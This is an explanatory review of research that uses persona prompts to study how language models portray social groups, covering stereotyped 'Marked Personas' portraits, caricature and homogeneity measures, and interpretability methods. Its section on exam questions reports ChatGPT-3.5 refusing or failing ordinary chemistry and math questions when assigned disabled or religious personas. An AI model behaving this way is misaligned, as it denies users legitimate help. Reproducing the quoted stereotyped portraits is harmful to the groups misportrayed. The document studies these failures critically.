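# Persona prompts as a probe of how language models represent social groups

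## What is a persona prompt, and what could it reveal?

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as, or describe, a person with a stated identity. Researchers use these prompts to study what a model has learned about social groups, such as those defined by race, gender, religion, nationality or political camp. The wording depends on the purpose. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) told models, "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." A survey researcher would be more likely to ask "How would an average Asian woman answer?" and add a poll question, for instance on immigration.

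The instruction to write a self-description doesn't mention looks, temperament or family, so if the reply dwells on them, the model supplied them. A researcher can then count how often they appear for one group compared with another. Cheng and colleagues use white people and men as the comparison groups because American writers tend to treat them as the default and leave their race or gender unmentioned. Linguists call such categories "unmarked". There is no correct reply to compare the model's with, because almost any self-description could come from some real Asian woman.

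The poll question comes closer to having a right answer, because pollsters have asked real people many such questions. Researchers use it to test whether the model's estimate of a group's opinions matches what its members report, and sometimes whether a model could replace survey respondents. The word "average" also changes the task from inventing one person to summarizing millions. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish between responding *as* a persona ("You are a Hispanic woman") and *about* one ("Think of a Hispanic woman"). They add an interview format, in which the model continues a transcript where the respondent has already stated her gender or race.

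### From a prompt to an answer

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which "all" might get a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. The software repeats these steps until the reply is complete, so the answer to a question is a probable continuation of the question.

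A persona prompt works the same way. The words "an Asian woman" become part of the context, and every later probability can depend on them. Because the picks are partly random, a single reply is only one of many possible replies, so Lutz and colleagues collect 100 for each persona prompt in their open-ended tasks.

The probabilities come from training on text. Jurafsky and Martin give a small example of how a model can pick up an association. If its training text repeatedly includes sentences like "The professor said that he", the model may learn to give male pronouns a higher probability after mentions of professors. It would learn this from being trained to predict the next word, without anyone writing a rule about professors.

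Inside the network, the model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model. Each layer computes a new list for every position in the text. These lists are the activations. In the standard design a layer adds to what it receives instead of overwriting it, so that, in simplified form,

new activations = old activations + attention output + feed-forward output.

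Attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones, while the feed-forward part processes each position separately. The model generates the next token from the activations at the last position after the final layer. As Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*, information about an earlier stretch of text can therefore reach the answer only through later positions. For example, what the model computes at the words "Asian woman" affects the reply only if later positions use it.

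So it helps to have separate words for the stages. A representation is information in the model's activations, in this case about a group. The readout is the later computation that turns this information into an answer. Expression is what the model writes or chooses.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Language models are first trained only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model follows instructions badly. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early example in which a model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced a similar request about the theory of gravity, which is a sensible continuation of the text but doesn't answer the request.

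Developers therefore train the model further, and all training after the base model is called post-training. They show the model example requests with good responses. They also show it pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust it to make the preferred one more probable. They reward it for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that aims to reduce harmful or biased output. It is rarely a separate stage, because developers include refusals among the example responses and harmless answers among the preferred ones. A difference between a released assistant and its base model is thus due to post-training as a whole, and attributing it to safety tuning requires further argument.

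*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write many characters, and post-training to refining one of them, the Assistant. On this account, when a chat model is given a persona prompt, the Assistant plays another character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the account explains.

Post-training also teaches refusal. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) defines refusals as responses that decline to answer the question. In a multiple-choice test, a model can refuse by choosing the option "unknown". *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes refusals for lack of knowledge from refusals on safety grounds, and a persona prompt can plausibly provoke either. A model might reply that it cannot know how an average Asian woman would answer, or it might decline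 to generalize about an ethnic group. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counts partial compliance separately from full compliance, and bare refusals separately from those that give a reason.

A model given a persona prompt sometimes drops the role and replies as an AI assistant. Lutz and colleagues remove such replies before they analyze the rest. That is reasonable when studying how models portray social groups, but it would be a mistake in a study of safety tuning, where dropping the role may be the effect of interest.

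### Four tools for looking inside

Researchers can read and alter a model's activations only if they can run its weights, so outsiders can't do this with most commercial systems. For the remaining models, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large set of methods. Four of them matter most for studying social groups.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the persona's gender, from a model's activations, while the model itself stays fixed. If the probe works on examples it has not seen, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. Zhang and colleagues warn that this does not show that the model uses the information, and that a probe sometimes learns the task from its training labels instead of detecting something the model had already computed.

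Steering means adding a chosen vector v to a model's activations during a run (new = old + αv, where α sets the strength) and observing how the output changes. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over prompts that bring out a trait, then subtract the average over prompts that bring out its opposite. The vector may also encode things other than the intended trait, in which case they also affect the output.

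In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies the activations at a chosen layer and position from one run into the other. If copying activations from the "an Asian man" run into the "an Asian woman" run changes the answer to the one the model gives for the man, then the activations at that layer and position carried something the answer depended on. Unlike a probe, patching gives causal evidence, but it can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

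A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually build one because a single number in the activations may respond to several unrelated concepts. There are typically 16 to 128 times as many features as numbers in the original activations, and researchers interpret each feature from the texts that activate it. The rewriting loses some detail, so the features describe the model only approximately.

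### Three meanings of "the model's view of a group"

Someone who asks whether a model "has" the stereotype that Asian women are quiet could be asking about the text the model produces. The word "quiet" may appear in a self-description, or the model may deny the generalization when a researcher asks about it directly. Openly asking for a judgment about a group is an explicit test.

A researcher could also test for an association implicitly, by giving the model a list of names and a list of adjectives and asking it to pair them, without mentioning ethnicity or asking for an opinion. If the model pairs "quiet" with Asian women's names more often than with other names, it associates the two, whatever it says when asked directly. An implicit test may get around a trained polite answer, but it still examines the model's output rather than the network's internal workings.

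Finally, the question could be about the information in the activations. A probe might find that they encode the persona's ethnicity, or that they place "Asian woman" near "quiet". Neither finding establishes what the model will write. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, splits this meaning into three questions: whether information about a group can be decoded from the activations, whether the internal arrangement of groups matches how their opinions differ, and whether the model's answers depend on any of it. A model could meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Laubrock draws a comparison with the psychology of judgment, in which a person can judge badly because useful cues are missing or because the person weighs the available cues wrongly.

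When two studies seem to disagree about whether a model is biased, it is worth checking first whether they measured the same thing.

### Knowing a stereotype and endorsing it

Cheng and colleagues define stereotypes, roughly, as traits that people broadly associate with a group in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies. Learning these associations helps a language model predict text. A model that has learned the stereotype of the quiet Asian woman, for example, can better predict the next line of a sitcom that plays on it, and also of an essay that attacks it. Saying that a model "knows" a stereotype may therefore mean only that it can use the association to make predictions.

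It is harder to tell whether a model endorses a stereotype, because it writes in many voices. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to attribute beliefs and values to the characters in a model's text, but much riskier to attribute them to the model, just as a bigoted villain in a story is no evidence that the author is bigoted. Researchers can test whether the stereotype shapes the output when the task gives no reason for it. For example, a model might draft a reference letter for a Ms. Huang and call her quiet although nothing in the notes describes her that way.

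*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) distinguishes between acknowledging that a group faces stereotyping and reproducing the stereotype. Its prompts included a "stereotyped-region expert", so a critic could object that the model merely recognized a familiar social pattern. The paper proposes neutral labels such as "Expert A" and "Expert B" as a further check. The same objection applies more strongly to a persona prompt, because it names the group and then asks for a portrayal.

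Suppose a model prompted to answer as an Asian woman writes, "I keep quiet in meetings." The sentence may draw on what Asian women have written about their own working lives, or equally on what other people have written about them. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives a reason to expect the latter. Online text rarely states its author's demographic identity. An Asian woman who posts about tax returns, for example, does not usually mention that she is one. Text that does contain the words "Asian woman" is more likely to be about such a person than by her, and an outsider may well have written it, so using the label in a prompt can lead the model to repeat how outsiders describe Asian women.

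Wang and colleagues suggest using names that hint at an identity as a partial remedy, because names appear next to what people write. They also point out that training rewards the more likely continuation, which favors a typical portrait of a group over the variety within it. They limit their argument to models trained in the common way on online text and make no claim about other methods, such as pretraining that incorporates human feedback.

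The remaining influence on a model's response to a persona prompt is compliance. An instruction to imagine being an Asian woman implies that her being Asian and a woman should make a difference, and a human writer given the same assignment would probably work both in, if only to show that they had followed the instruction. Post-training strengthens this habit of doing what the prompt asks. An assistant could therefore produce a more stereotyped portrait than its base model because it follows the prompt's implied request more closely, without any change in what it represents about the group. This mixture of influences complicates all the portrait studies, which compare what models write for different groups.

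### What safety tuning could change

Suppose a base model's portraits are full of stereotypes and the tuned assistant's are not. At least three different changes inside the model could explain the difference.

The model may still have the representation, but something blocks or reduces its effect on the output. This is called suppression. It is like a library moving a book from the open shelves to a locked room, where readers won't come across it.

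Erasure means that the information can no longer be recovered from the activations. The library has pulped the book, and no key will help.

In reorganization, the information survives, but its direction in the activations, its layer, or its relation to other concepts changes. It is like a library book that has been moved from the travel section to colonial history, two floors up. A reader who checks the old shelf may wrongly conclude that the book is gone.

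A model can produce the same bland self-description whether a stereotype has been suppressed, erased or reorganized, but the practical consequences differ. A suppressed stereotype could return when a user rewords the request or a company trains the model further. An erased one would have to be learned again. A reorganized one might stay out of self-descriptions but appear in a task nobody has checked. The three can also occur together, for different groups or at different layers, and distinguishing them requires tests designed to do so.

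According to what Laubrock, following earlier work, calls the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it what format and style to use in its responses. If that is right, suppression should be the common case. But post-training can change weights throughout the network, including the early layers, so the hypothesis needs to be tested for each kind of information.

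Tuning meant to remove a stereotype should remove the link between the group and the trait, while leaving the model able to recognize the group. A model that could no longer distinguish an Asian woman from anyone else would translate and summarize poorly. If a probe detects a persona's ethnicity equally well before and after tuning, that gives little evidence about the stereotype, because tuning could have removed it and kept the category.

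Answering this directly would require running the same persona prompts on a base model and its post-trained version, and measuring the activations in both. Few studies do all of this. The comparison is also awkward because a base model may not treat "Describe yourself" as an instruction. The interview format is one way around this, since a base model can continue a transcript without post-training.

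## What do model-written characters show about social groups?

Researchers can ask almost any model, even a commercial one, to write characters and then compare the words it uses for different groups. But this method captures only what the model writes. *Marked Personas* did not measure activations or compare an assistant with its own base model, and neither did later studies of caricature and sameness.

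### Finding the words that set a group apart

Cheng and colleagues combined five racial or ethnic labels (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and white) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person) to get 15 groups. They wrote six prompts of varying wording and length for each group and gave them to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They collected 15 replies to each prompt from each model, which made 90 portraits per group per model and 2,700 in total. Both models date from 2022 or 2023, so the findings are now historical, but the method is still useful.

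In one GPT-4 portrait, an Asian woman has almond-shaped eyes, "quiet strength and wisdom" and a petite frame. A white man looks in the mirror, notes his pale skin and mentions sunscreen. To find out whether such differences are systematic, Cheng and colleagues looked for words that appear reliably more often for a marked group than for the unmarked ones. Simple ratios of word counts are inadequate for this, because a rare word that occurs twice in one set of texts and never in the other has an infinite ratio.

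They therefore used weighted log-odds with a prior, a method that Monroe and colleagues published in 2008 as "Fightin' Words". Suppose a word occurs y times among the n words written about one group, and y′ times among the n′ words written about the comparison group. The prior comes from a background collection, here the other portraits, in which the word occurs a times among A words. The difference in log-odds is

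δ = ln[(y + a) / (n + A − y − a)] − ln[(y′ + a) / (n′ + A − y′ − a)]

and dividing it by its approximate standard error gives the z-score:

z = δ / √[1/(y + a) + 1/(y′ + a)].

In an invented example, "petite" occurs 12 times in 1,000 words about Asian women, twice in 1,000 words about white people and 3 times in 1,000 words of background text. Then δ = ln(15/1,985) − ln(5/1,995) ≈ 1.10, so the odds of the word are about three times as high for Asian women as for white people. The standard error is √(1/15 + 1/5) ≈ 0.52, so z ≈ 2.1. This is above the usual threshold of 1.96, which chance alone would pass about one time in 20.

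If "jade" occurs twice for Asian women, never for white people and once in the background, its δ is also about 1.10. But its standard error is √(1/3 + 1) ≈ 1.15, so z is only 0.95. The two words look equally distinctive by δ, but the evidence for "jade" is much weaker.

For a group such as Asian women, a word has to pass this test twice, once against the portraits of white people and once against the portraits of men. If "petite" never occurs in 1,000 words about men, its second z-score is about 2.6, and it makes the list. These are some of the distinguishing words that Cheng and colleagues found in GPT-4's portraits:

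| Portraits of | Distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| White people | blue, blonde, freckles, hazel |
| Men | beard, jawline, sports, jeans |
| Black women | strength, resilience, braids, crown |
| Asian women | petite, delicate, silky, golden |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, modest, intricate, flowing |
| Latina women | vibrant, curves, rhythm, indigenous |
| Nonbinary people | identity, norms, pronouns, expectations |

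Two other statistical methods picked out many of the same words. One was a classifier that told the groups apart with 96% accuracy in text from GPT-4 and 92% in text from GPT-3.5, even after Cheng and colleagues deleted pronouns and explicit references to race and gender.

### How praise can stereotype

These portraits are almost entirely positive. On a standard sentiment scale from −1 to +1, GPT-4's portraits averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93. None of the main distinguishing words scored as negative, so a filter for insults would not have caught any of the portraits.

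Cheng and colleagues argue that the praise still does harm. "Petite" describes a woman by comparison with a norm, which they take to be white. Both models used "resilience" mostly for Black women and other women of color. The word fits the figure of the Strong Black Woman, which earlier research had linked to psychological distress and poor health. If a character is admired for enduring hardship, the hardship starts to look like a normal part of her life. Some compliments also imply an insult to everyone else in the group. GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, which makes sense mainly if a reader would otherwise expect a woman to be dependent.

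Some words on the list aren't stereotypes. Many Black women have braids, so a portrait that mentions them may simply be accurate. The researchers use statistics to find differences, then draw on their knowledge of American history and media to decide which ones are harmful. Portraits written by people help with that judgment because they show how much of this detail a human writer would include.

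Kambhatla and colleagues asked Black and white Americans to describe themselves, both as they were and as they imagined they would be if they were the other race. White participants' portraits of themselves as Black contained the most stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues later gave the models the same prompt and counted words from a published list of traits that Americans associate with Black and white people. A larger share of the models' words than of the human writers' words came from this list, but the human writers used a wider range of the listed words, including unflattering ones. The models kept to words like "tall" and "athletic" and never used terms such as "lazy", "criminal" or "violent".

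The list of Black stereotypes has a weakness. GPT-3.5 used more words from it in white portraits than in Black ones, because the model also described white men as tall and athletic. The human comparison covers only two of the five ethnic groups, so it can't show whether GPT-4's portraits of Asian women were more stereotyped than human-written ones would have been.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias produced the relentless positivity. OpenAI had published a rubric for people rating model outputs, but its closest thing to a rule against stereotypes concerned text that "denigrates a protected class", and praise would not break that rule. They couldn't confirm their suspicion because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the models they used.

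Two later studies found a similarly positive tone in other tasks. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three models to list 50 characteristics for each of 87 social categories. The lists from two chat models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral, were positive on average (0.19 and 0.26, where zero is neutral), while those from the base version of Llama 3 were neutral (−0.03). All three models divided their lists among topics such as ability, morality and appearance much as people did, with correlations of 0.93 or higher. These results are consistent with chat training changing the tone of stereotypes more than their subject matter. However, Llama 3 is not the base model of either chatbot, so differences in training data could also explain the difference in tone.

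Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked 97 people and three chat models to rate how warm and competent society considers seven groups, including lesbians and nonbinary people. The average human ratings ran from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, and the models' from 3 to 4. Gemini 1.5 Flash diverged from people in how it placed the groups relative to one another, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 placed them in much the same relative positions as people did, even though their higher ratings made them sound kinder.

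### Measuring caricature

Identity is a reasonable thing to write about when a prompt asks for a self-description. It is more telling when a character keeps writing about identity even though the prompt sets another topic. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write what various people might post on an online forum. When the topic was "Computers and Electronics", the posts by "a person" were on topic, while the posts by "a nonbinary person" were about identity.

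Cheng, Piccardi and Yang define a caricature as a portrait that makes its subject recognizable and exaggerates the features that do so. To measure caricature, they generated 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic, along with default texts that had a topic but no particular persona, and texts that had a persona but no topic. They then trained a classifier to distinguish a persona's texts on a topic from the default texts on that topic. Accuracy no better than chance would mean there was no caricature, but the classifier nearly always succeeded. In an interview format, its average accuracy was above 95% for every persona.

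Being recognizable isn't a fault in itself, since groups do differ in their opinions. So the next step measures exaggeration. The weighted log-odds method picks out the words typical of the persona texts and those typical of the topic texts. A separate language model turns each word, in its context, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting the average embedding of the topic words from that of the persona words gives an axis V, which points from topic toward persona. For each set of texts, the researchers compute the average cosine similarity c with this axis. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Finally,

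exaggeration = (c for persona and topic − c for topic only) / (c for persona only − c for topic only).

Suppose the default posts about computers score −0.20 on the axis, the persona texts without a topic score 0.40, and the nonbinary person's posts about computers score 0.10. The exaggeration is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, so those posts are halfway between an ordinary post about computers and a text only about being nonbinary.

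In the forum setting, average scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. General, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, because they give the model less to write about besides the persona.

Women scored low, but the score only measures how much a persona's label dominates the reply, and a reply can stay on topic and still be sexist. Given no topic, GPT-4 wrote one woman who posted happily about her new vacuum cleaner. The default "person" is also an unreliable baseline, because English speakers often take the word to mean a man. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang warn that the persona end of their axis describes one kind of simulation, not the model's general representation of a group. The embeddings come from another model, so they aren't GPT-4's activations either. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating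 groups of agents, includes a more recent reproduction of the study, but it uses GPT-3.5.

### Measuring sameness

A model could avoid insults and caricature and still write every Hispanic man the same way. To see whether models' answers vary as much as people's, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans and asked them and four models the same questions. One question was "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" Others concerned political issues or asked whether a message was toxic. For each of 16 identities, they collected 100 answers per question from people and 100 from each model.

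The researchers had some participants answer as themselves and others imitate a group they didn't belong to, to test whether models sound more like outsiders than members. For every model answer, they found the most similar answer in each human set, then repeated the comparison with five other measures of similarity. For the question about life in America, four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. Speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 described its views as "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me".

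The result for white people disappeared on political questions, where only 15 of 48 comparisons favored the outsiders. Identity made little difference to people's judgments of whether messages were toxic, so there was little to misportray. The idea that models repeat what outsiders write about a group therefore has decent support, but only for some groups and questions.

Wang and colleagues then measured variety. One of their four measures embeds all the answers and averages the distance between every pair:

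diversity = average of [1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)] over all pairs of answers i and j.

The others count unusual words and phrases, measure the total variance of the embeddings, and count how many points of a five-point scale the answers cover. On nearly every measure, all four models were less varied than the people. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points. When asked about nonbinary life, the models repeatedly described people ignoring the character's pronouns, while one nonbinary participant explained that either "he" or "they" was fine. Making GPT-4's word choices more random didn't help much, because it started to write gibberish before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

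One of the four models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on example conversations from which its developers had removed refusals and moralizing, and it also flattened people. Safety tuning therefore can't be the only cause, which fits Wang and colleagues' argument about the basic training objective, though they think alignment training probably made the GPT models especially flat. Wizard Vicuna was still trained on conversations, so its results can't show how varied a base model would have been.

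The same problem appears in multiple-choice surveys. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared GPT-4 and the largest Llama model with respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey. It measured the variation ratio, which is the share of people who don't give the most popular answer. On abortion, that share was below 5% in 40% of the real demographic subgroups and 80% of the simulated ones. A model can thus get the majority opinion right and still misrepresent the group by leaving out nearly everyone who disagrees.

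Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, compared a model's portrayals of different groups with each other instead of with real people. They had GPT-3.5 write 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. The model wrote 500 texts about each group in each of 13 formats, from biographies to horror stories. They embedded the texts and computed the cosine similarity of each pair from the same prompt. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than texts about white Americans, by 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively.

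Women's texts were more alike than men's by only 0.037 standard deviations. The difference is statistically significant, but nearly any difference would be with 13 million pairs, and the pairs are far from independent because each text belongs to 499 of them. The ethnic differences are more convincing. They appeared with all seven ways of computing the embeddings, and Lee and colleagues found them both in texts about hardship and in texts about other things. GPT-3.5's tendency to write about hardship more often for minorities therefore explains only part of these differences.

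There is still a risk that the embedding model adds a bias of its own. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided embeddings by having GPT-4 complete descriptions of 18 kinds of situation with a single word or expression. They then calculated the probability that two randomly chosen completions differ:

probability of differentiation = 1 − Σ pₖ²,

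where pₖ is the share of completions that use expression k. If half the completions are "nervous", 30% are "proud" and 20% are "tired", the result is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. With this method the bias turned out to be brittle, shifting with the situation and the wording of the prompt.

*Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain* (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, and most of the six showed homogeneity bias when they wrote stories about four groups defined by race and gender. The study also examined the probabilities behind each word to see whether the models had fewer plausible continuations when they wrote about some groups. The usual measure of this is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is low when one continuation dominates. Differences in this uncertainty did not explain the bias. This is plausible because entropy can be the same whether a model is choosing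 between "brave" and "strong" or between "plumber" and "spy", though only the second choice would make the story different.

Similarity scores also need a sensible baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended questions. Answers to the same prompt had a similarity of about 0.7, but much of that came from a shared language, topic, length and chatty style. Comparisons between groups are less affected by this problem because every group gets the same formats. The group label can still raise a group's score, for instance if most texts about Hispanic Americans include a line about heritage.

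### From the text to the representation

Some of these patterns surely come from the genre. A model prompted for a first-person self-description tends to have the character look in a mirror and describe what they see, which explains why the portraits mention hair and skin so often. It doesn't explain why only some of the characters are "delicate", and the groups also differ in other genres. When Cheng and colleagues asked for stories, the distinguishing words for unmarked groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop", while stories about Asian characters featured martial arts. The forum posts and trait lists weren't self-portraits of this kind either.

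It is harder to rule out that the model is writing what the prompter seems to want. People do this too, which may be why the participants who had to imagine being Black wrote the most stereotyped portraits. For a different purpose, Wang and colleagues gave the models personas with no protected identity, such as an astrological sign, a personality type or a few invented facts about a cat and a favorite meal. These varied GPT-4's answers at least as much as race or gender did, and answers written for the invented individuals often included details from the prompt. Since almost any label can change what a model writes, a change when the prompt contains "Asian woman" is weak evidence that the model represents Asian women in any special way.

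Leaving identity out of the prompt removes the hint. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases* used such prompts to collect 500,000 outputs from five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The models were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to omit characters from racial, gender or sexual minorities, or to put them in subordinate roles. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) also found gender bias in Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to an open-ended story prompt. Compliance with a persona can't account for these results. But they mainly show whom a model puts in a story and in what role, not how it would describe a given person.

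Even in a persona study, compliance with the prompt doesn't fully explain the model's word choices, because the prompt never mentioned "petite" or "resilience". The model must have learned to connect those words with those groups. A model-written character is therefore fairly good evidence that an association exists, but poor evidence of its strength, since the model may exaggerate the association to comply with the prompt.

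Missing words are harder to interpret, since either suppression or erasure could have kept "lazy" and "criminal" out of GPT-4's portraits of Black people. A model's output can also depend heavily on the prompt. For four of Cheng and colleagues' six prompts, 67% to 100% of ChatGPT's replies contained language that looked like a refusal. None of its replies to the other two did, and those portraits resembled the other models' portraits. When Cheng and colleagues asked for a description of a group member "that you dislike", the sentiment turned negative, so the models could still write unkind portraits on request. But a change in average sentiment can't show whether they insulted each group with its own stereotypes.

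## What changes when a model answers as a group member?

A chemistry question has a correct answer, unlike a request to describe oneself as an Asian woman. If a model regularly gets chemistry questions right as "a human" and wrong as "a religious person", the assigned identity must be responsible, because nothing else in the prompt changed. Researchers have applied this design to exam questions, conversations, hate-speech labels and unfinished sentences.

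These studies use persona prompts, mostly on post-trained models. None measures activations or compares an assistant with its own base model, but they can still help explain why an answer changes. The model may apply a stereotype it has learned, imitate the way people write about the group, or tend to refuse when certain groups come up. The change may also have nothing to do with the group, because almost any change to a prompt alters some answers.

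### Exam questions in character

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT-3.5 questions from 24 datasets, on subjects from mathematics and programming to law and ethics. They assigned it 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics. They used three instructions and ran each three times, so every score is an average of nine runs.

The model scored on average at least 35% lower when it answered as a physically disabled person or a religious person than when it answered as "a human". These drops are relative, so a 35% drop would take a score of 60% down to 39%. The religious persona's largest drop was 69%, in college chemistry. The man, woman and white person personas had no significant overall drop.

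When Gupta and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 directly, it answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. When they gave it a math problem and the persona of a physically disabled person, it often replied that it couldn't do calculations because of its disability. With the persona of a Trump supporter, it replied that it was not well versed in transition metals. They conclude that alignment has only a "surface-level" effect and leaves a deeper bias in place.

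The contrast doesn't establish suppression, because the model may have been giving the kind of answer the prompt seemed to call for. One of the three instructions was to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which implies that the persona's abilities differ from the model's. Even so, the model supplied the link between disability and incompetence, just as it supplied "petite" in the self-descriptions.

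Chance is unlikely to explain the largest effects, since the disabled persona did significantly worse than an able-bodied one on 23 of the 24 datasets. Assigning a role does not lower scores by itself, because the persona "a human" did as well as no persona. The finding that 80% of the personas showed bias is weaker, because a significant drop on one dataset was enough to count. With 24 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, a persona with no real effect would have a 45% chance of at least one such drop.

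Refusals made up 58% of the errors for the disabled persona and 49% for the religious one, but less than 11% for personas defined by race, gender or politics. Gupta and colleagues then compared pairs of personas only on questions that the model had attempted as both personas. The gaps in score shrank where refusals had been common, but they didn't disappear. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter still scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter. That is one of the more extreme results from many comparisons, and it comes from a single run on a set of just 99 questions.

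They also tried adding instructions not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to assume the persona was as competent as any human. None of these helped much, perhaps because the original instruction to stay in character was still in the prompt. Making the persona an expert did help, for instance using "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. So the model still had much of the knowledge it needed, and the persona affected whether the model used that knowledge.

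A better test of role-playing would state the identity and ask for the correct answer, without telling the model to reflect the persona's abilities. If the gap disappeared, the original instruction would be the likely cause. Giving the base model the same questions, written as an exam transcript with a stated identity, would show whether the gap existed before post-training. Gupta and colleagues say they don't know whether the refusals came from pretraining, from training on human preferences or from filters added afterward.

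### Does the effect persist in newer models?

Even in 2023, the size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Gupta and colleagues tested 12 of the personas on three other models, using one instruction and one run. GPT-4-Turbo's overall score differed significantly from its score as "a human" for only five personas, and the gap for disability was much smaller. But a newer release of ChatGPT-3.5 showed bias for all 12.

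Later studies still find that personas change performance. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) tested models on tasks that require a series of actions. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by up to 19% under racial personas, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy in a card game fell by up to 26.2%. Some scores rose, and DeepSeek V3's scores changed about as much under profession personas. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), ChatGPT-4o and a medical version of Llama 3 made predictions about drug safety under 25 personas. Accuracy improved for many personas when the researchers excluded cases where the model cited identity as its reason, but differences between personas remained. These models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

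How much of this has anything to do with social groups? In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks, using personas that should make no difference. Some had only a name, and others only a favorite color. The researchers measured robustness as the worst result among these personas, compared with no persona:

robustness = minimum over irrelevant personas p of [accuracy with p − accuracy without a persona].

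The worst drops were almost 30 percentage points. Reporting only the worst result tends to exaggerate the problem, because the worst of many noisy results will usually be a drop even if personas have no effect. But irrelevant personas often lowered scores significantly in all nine models, including the largest. Names such as Muhammad or Fatima may also suggest a religion or ethnicity, so colors are a cleaner control than names.

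Any study of group personas could include this control. Suppose a model scores 80% with no persona, between 72% and 79% with various favorite colors, and 74% as a religious person. The religious persona lowers the score by six points, but so does a favorite color of green. Only a score well outside the range for the colors would suggest that religion mattered.

Comparing groups with each other also helps. *From Single to Societal* (2025) measured how often models stuck to their initial answers when they solved problems together. GPT-4o did so 17.3% of the time without a persona, 14.7% as a white person and 13.8% as a Black person. Mentioning race seems to have mattered more than which of these two races was mentioned. The wording matters too. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), even cues about the user's identity lowered accuracy on a set of moral judgments by up to seven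 points.

### Who is the default person?

If a model defaults to a particular kind of person when the prompt doesn't specify one, naming that kind of person should change its answer very little. Tan and Lee (2025) used this idea in *Unmasking Implicit Bias* to look for a default persona. They used GPT-4o to generate 100 social scenarios, ten for each of ten settings such as hiring, healthcare and housing. In half of them, one character had power over the other, for example as a supervisor.

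Five models then wrote what the responding character would say, with and without stated identities for the two characters, who always had the unisex names Alex and Blake. The abstract mentions nine demographic axes, but the paper lists eight: race, gender, age, religion, politics, disability, nationality and physical appearance. For each pair of identities, Tan and Lee computed the cosine distance between the embeddings of the reply written with identities and the reply written without them.

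The replies changed least when the responder was able-bodied (in all five models), middle-aged, native-born or atheist (in four each), or white, centrist or average-looking (in three each). The abstract also describes the default person as male, but among responders, men were closest to the default in two models and women in two others.

Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged which reply was more helpful, honest and harmless. Male and atheist responders had the lowest win rates on their axes in all five models, and native-born responders did in three. These responders should have done well if the models simply favored their default person. Conservative and "ugly-looking" responders also came last on their axes in all five. GPT-4o mini's judgments agreed only moderately with those of human judges (Cohen's kappa of 0.447, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

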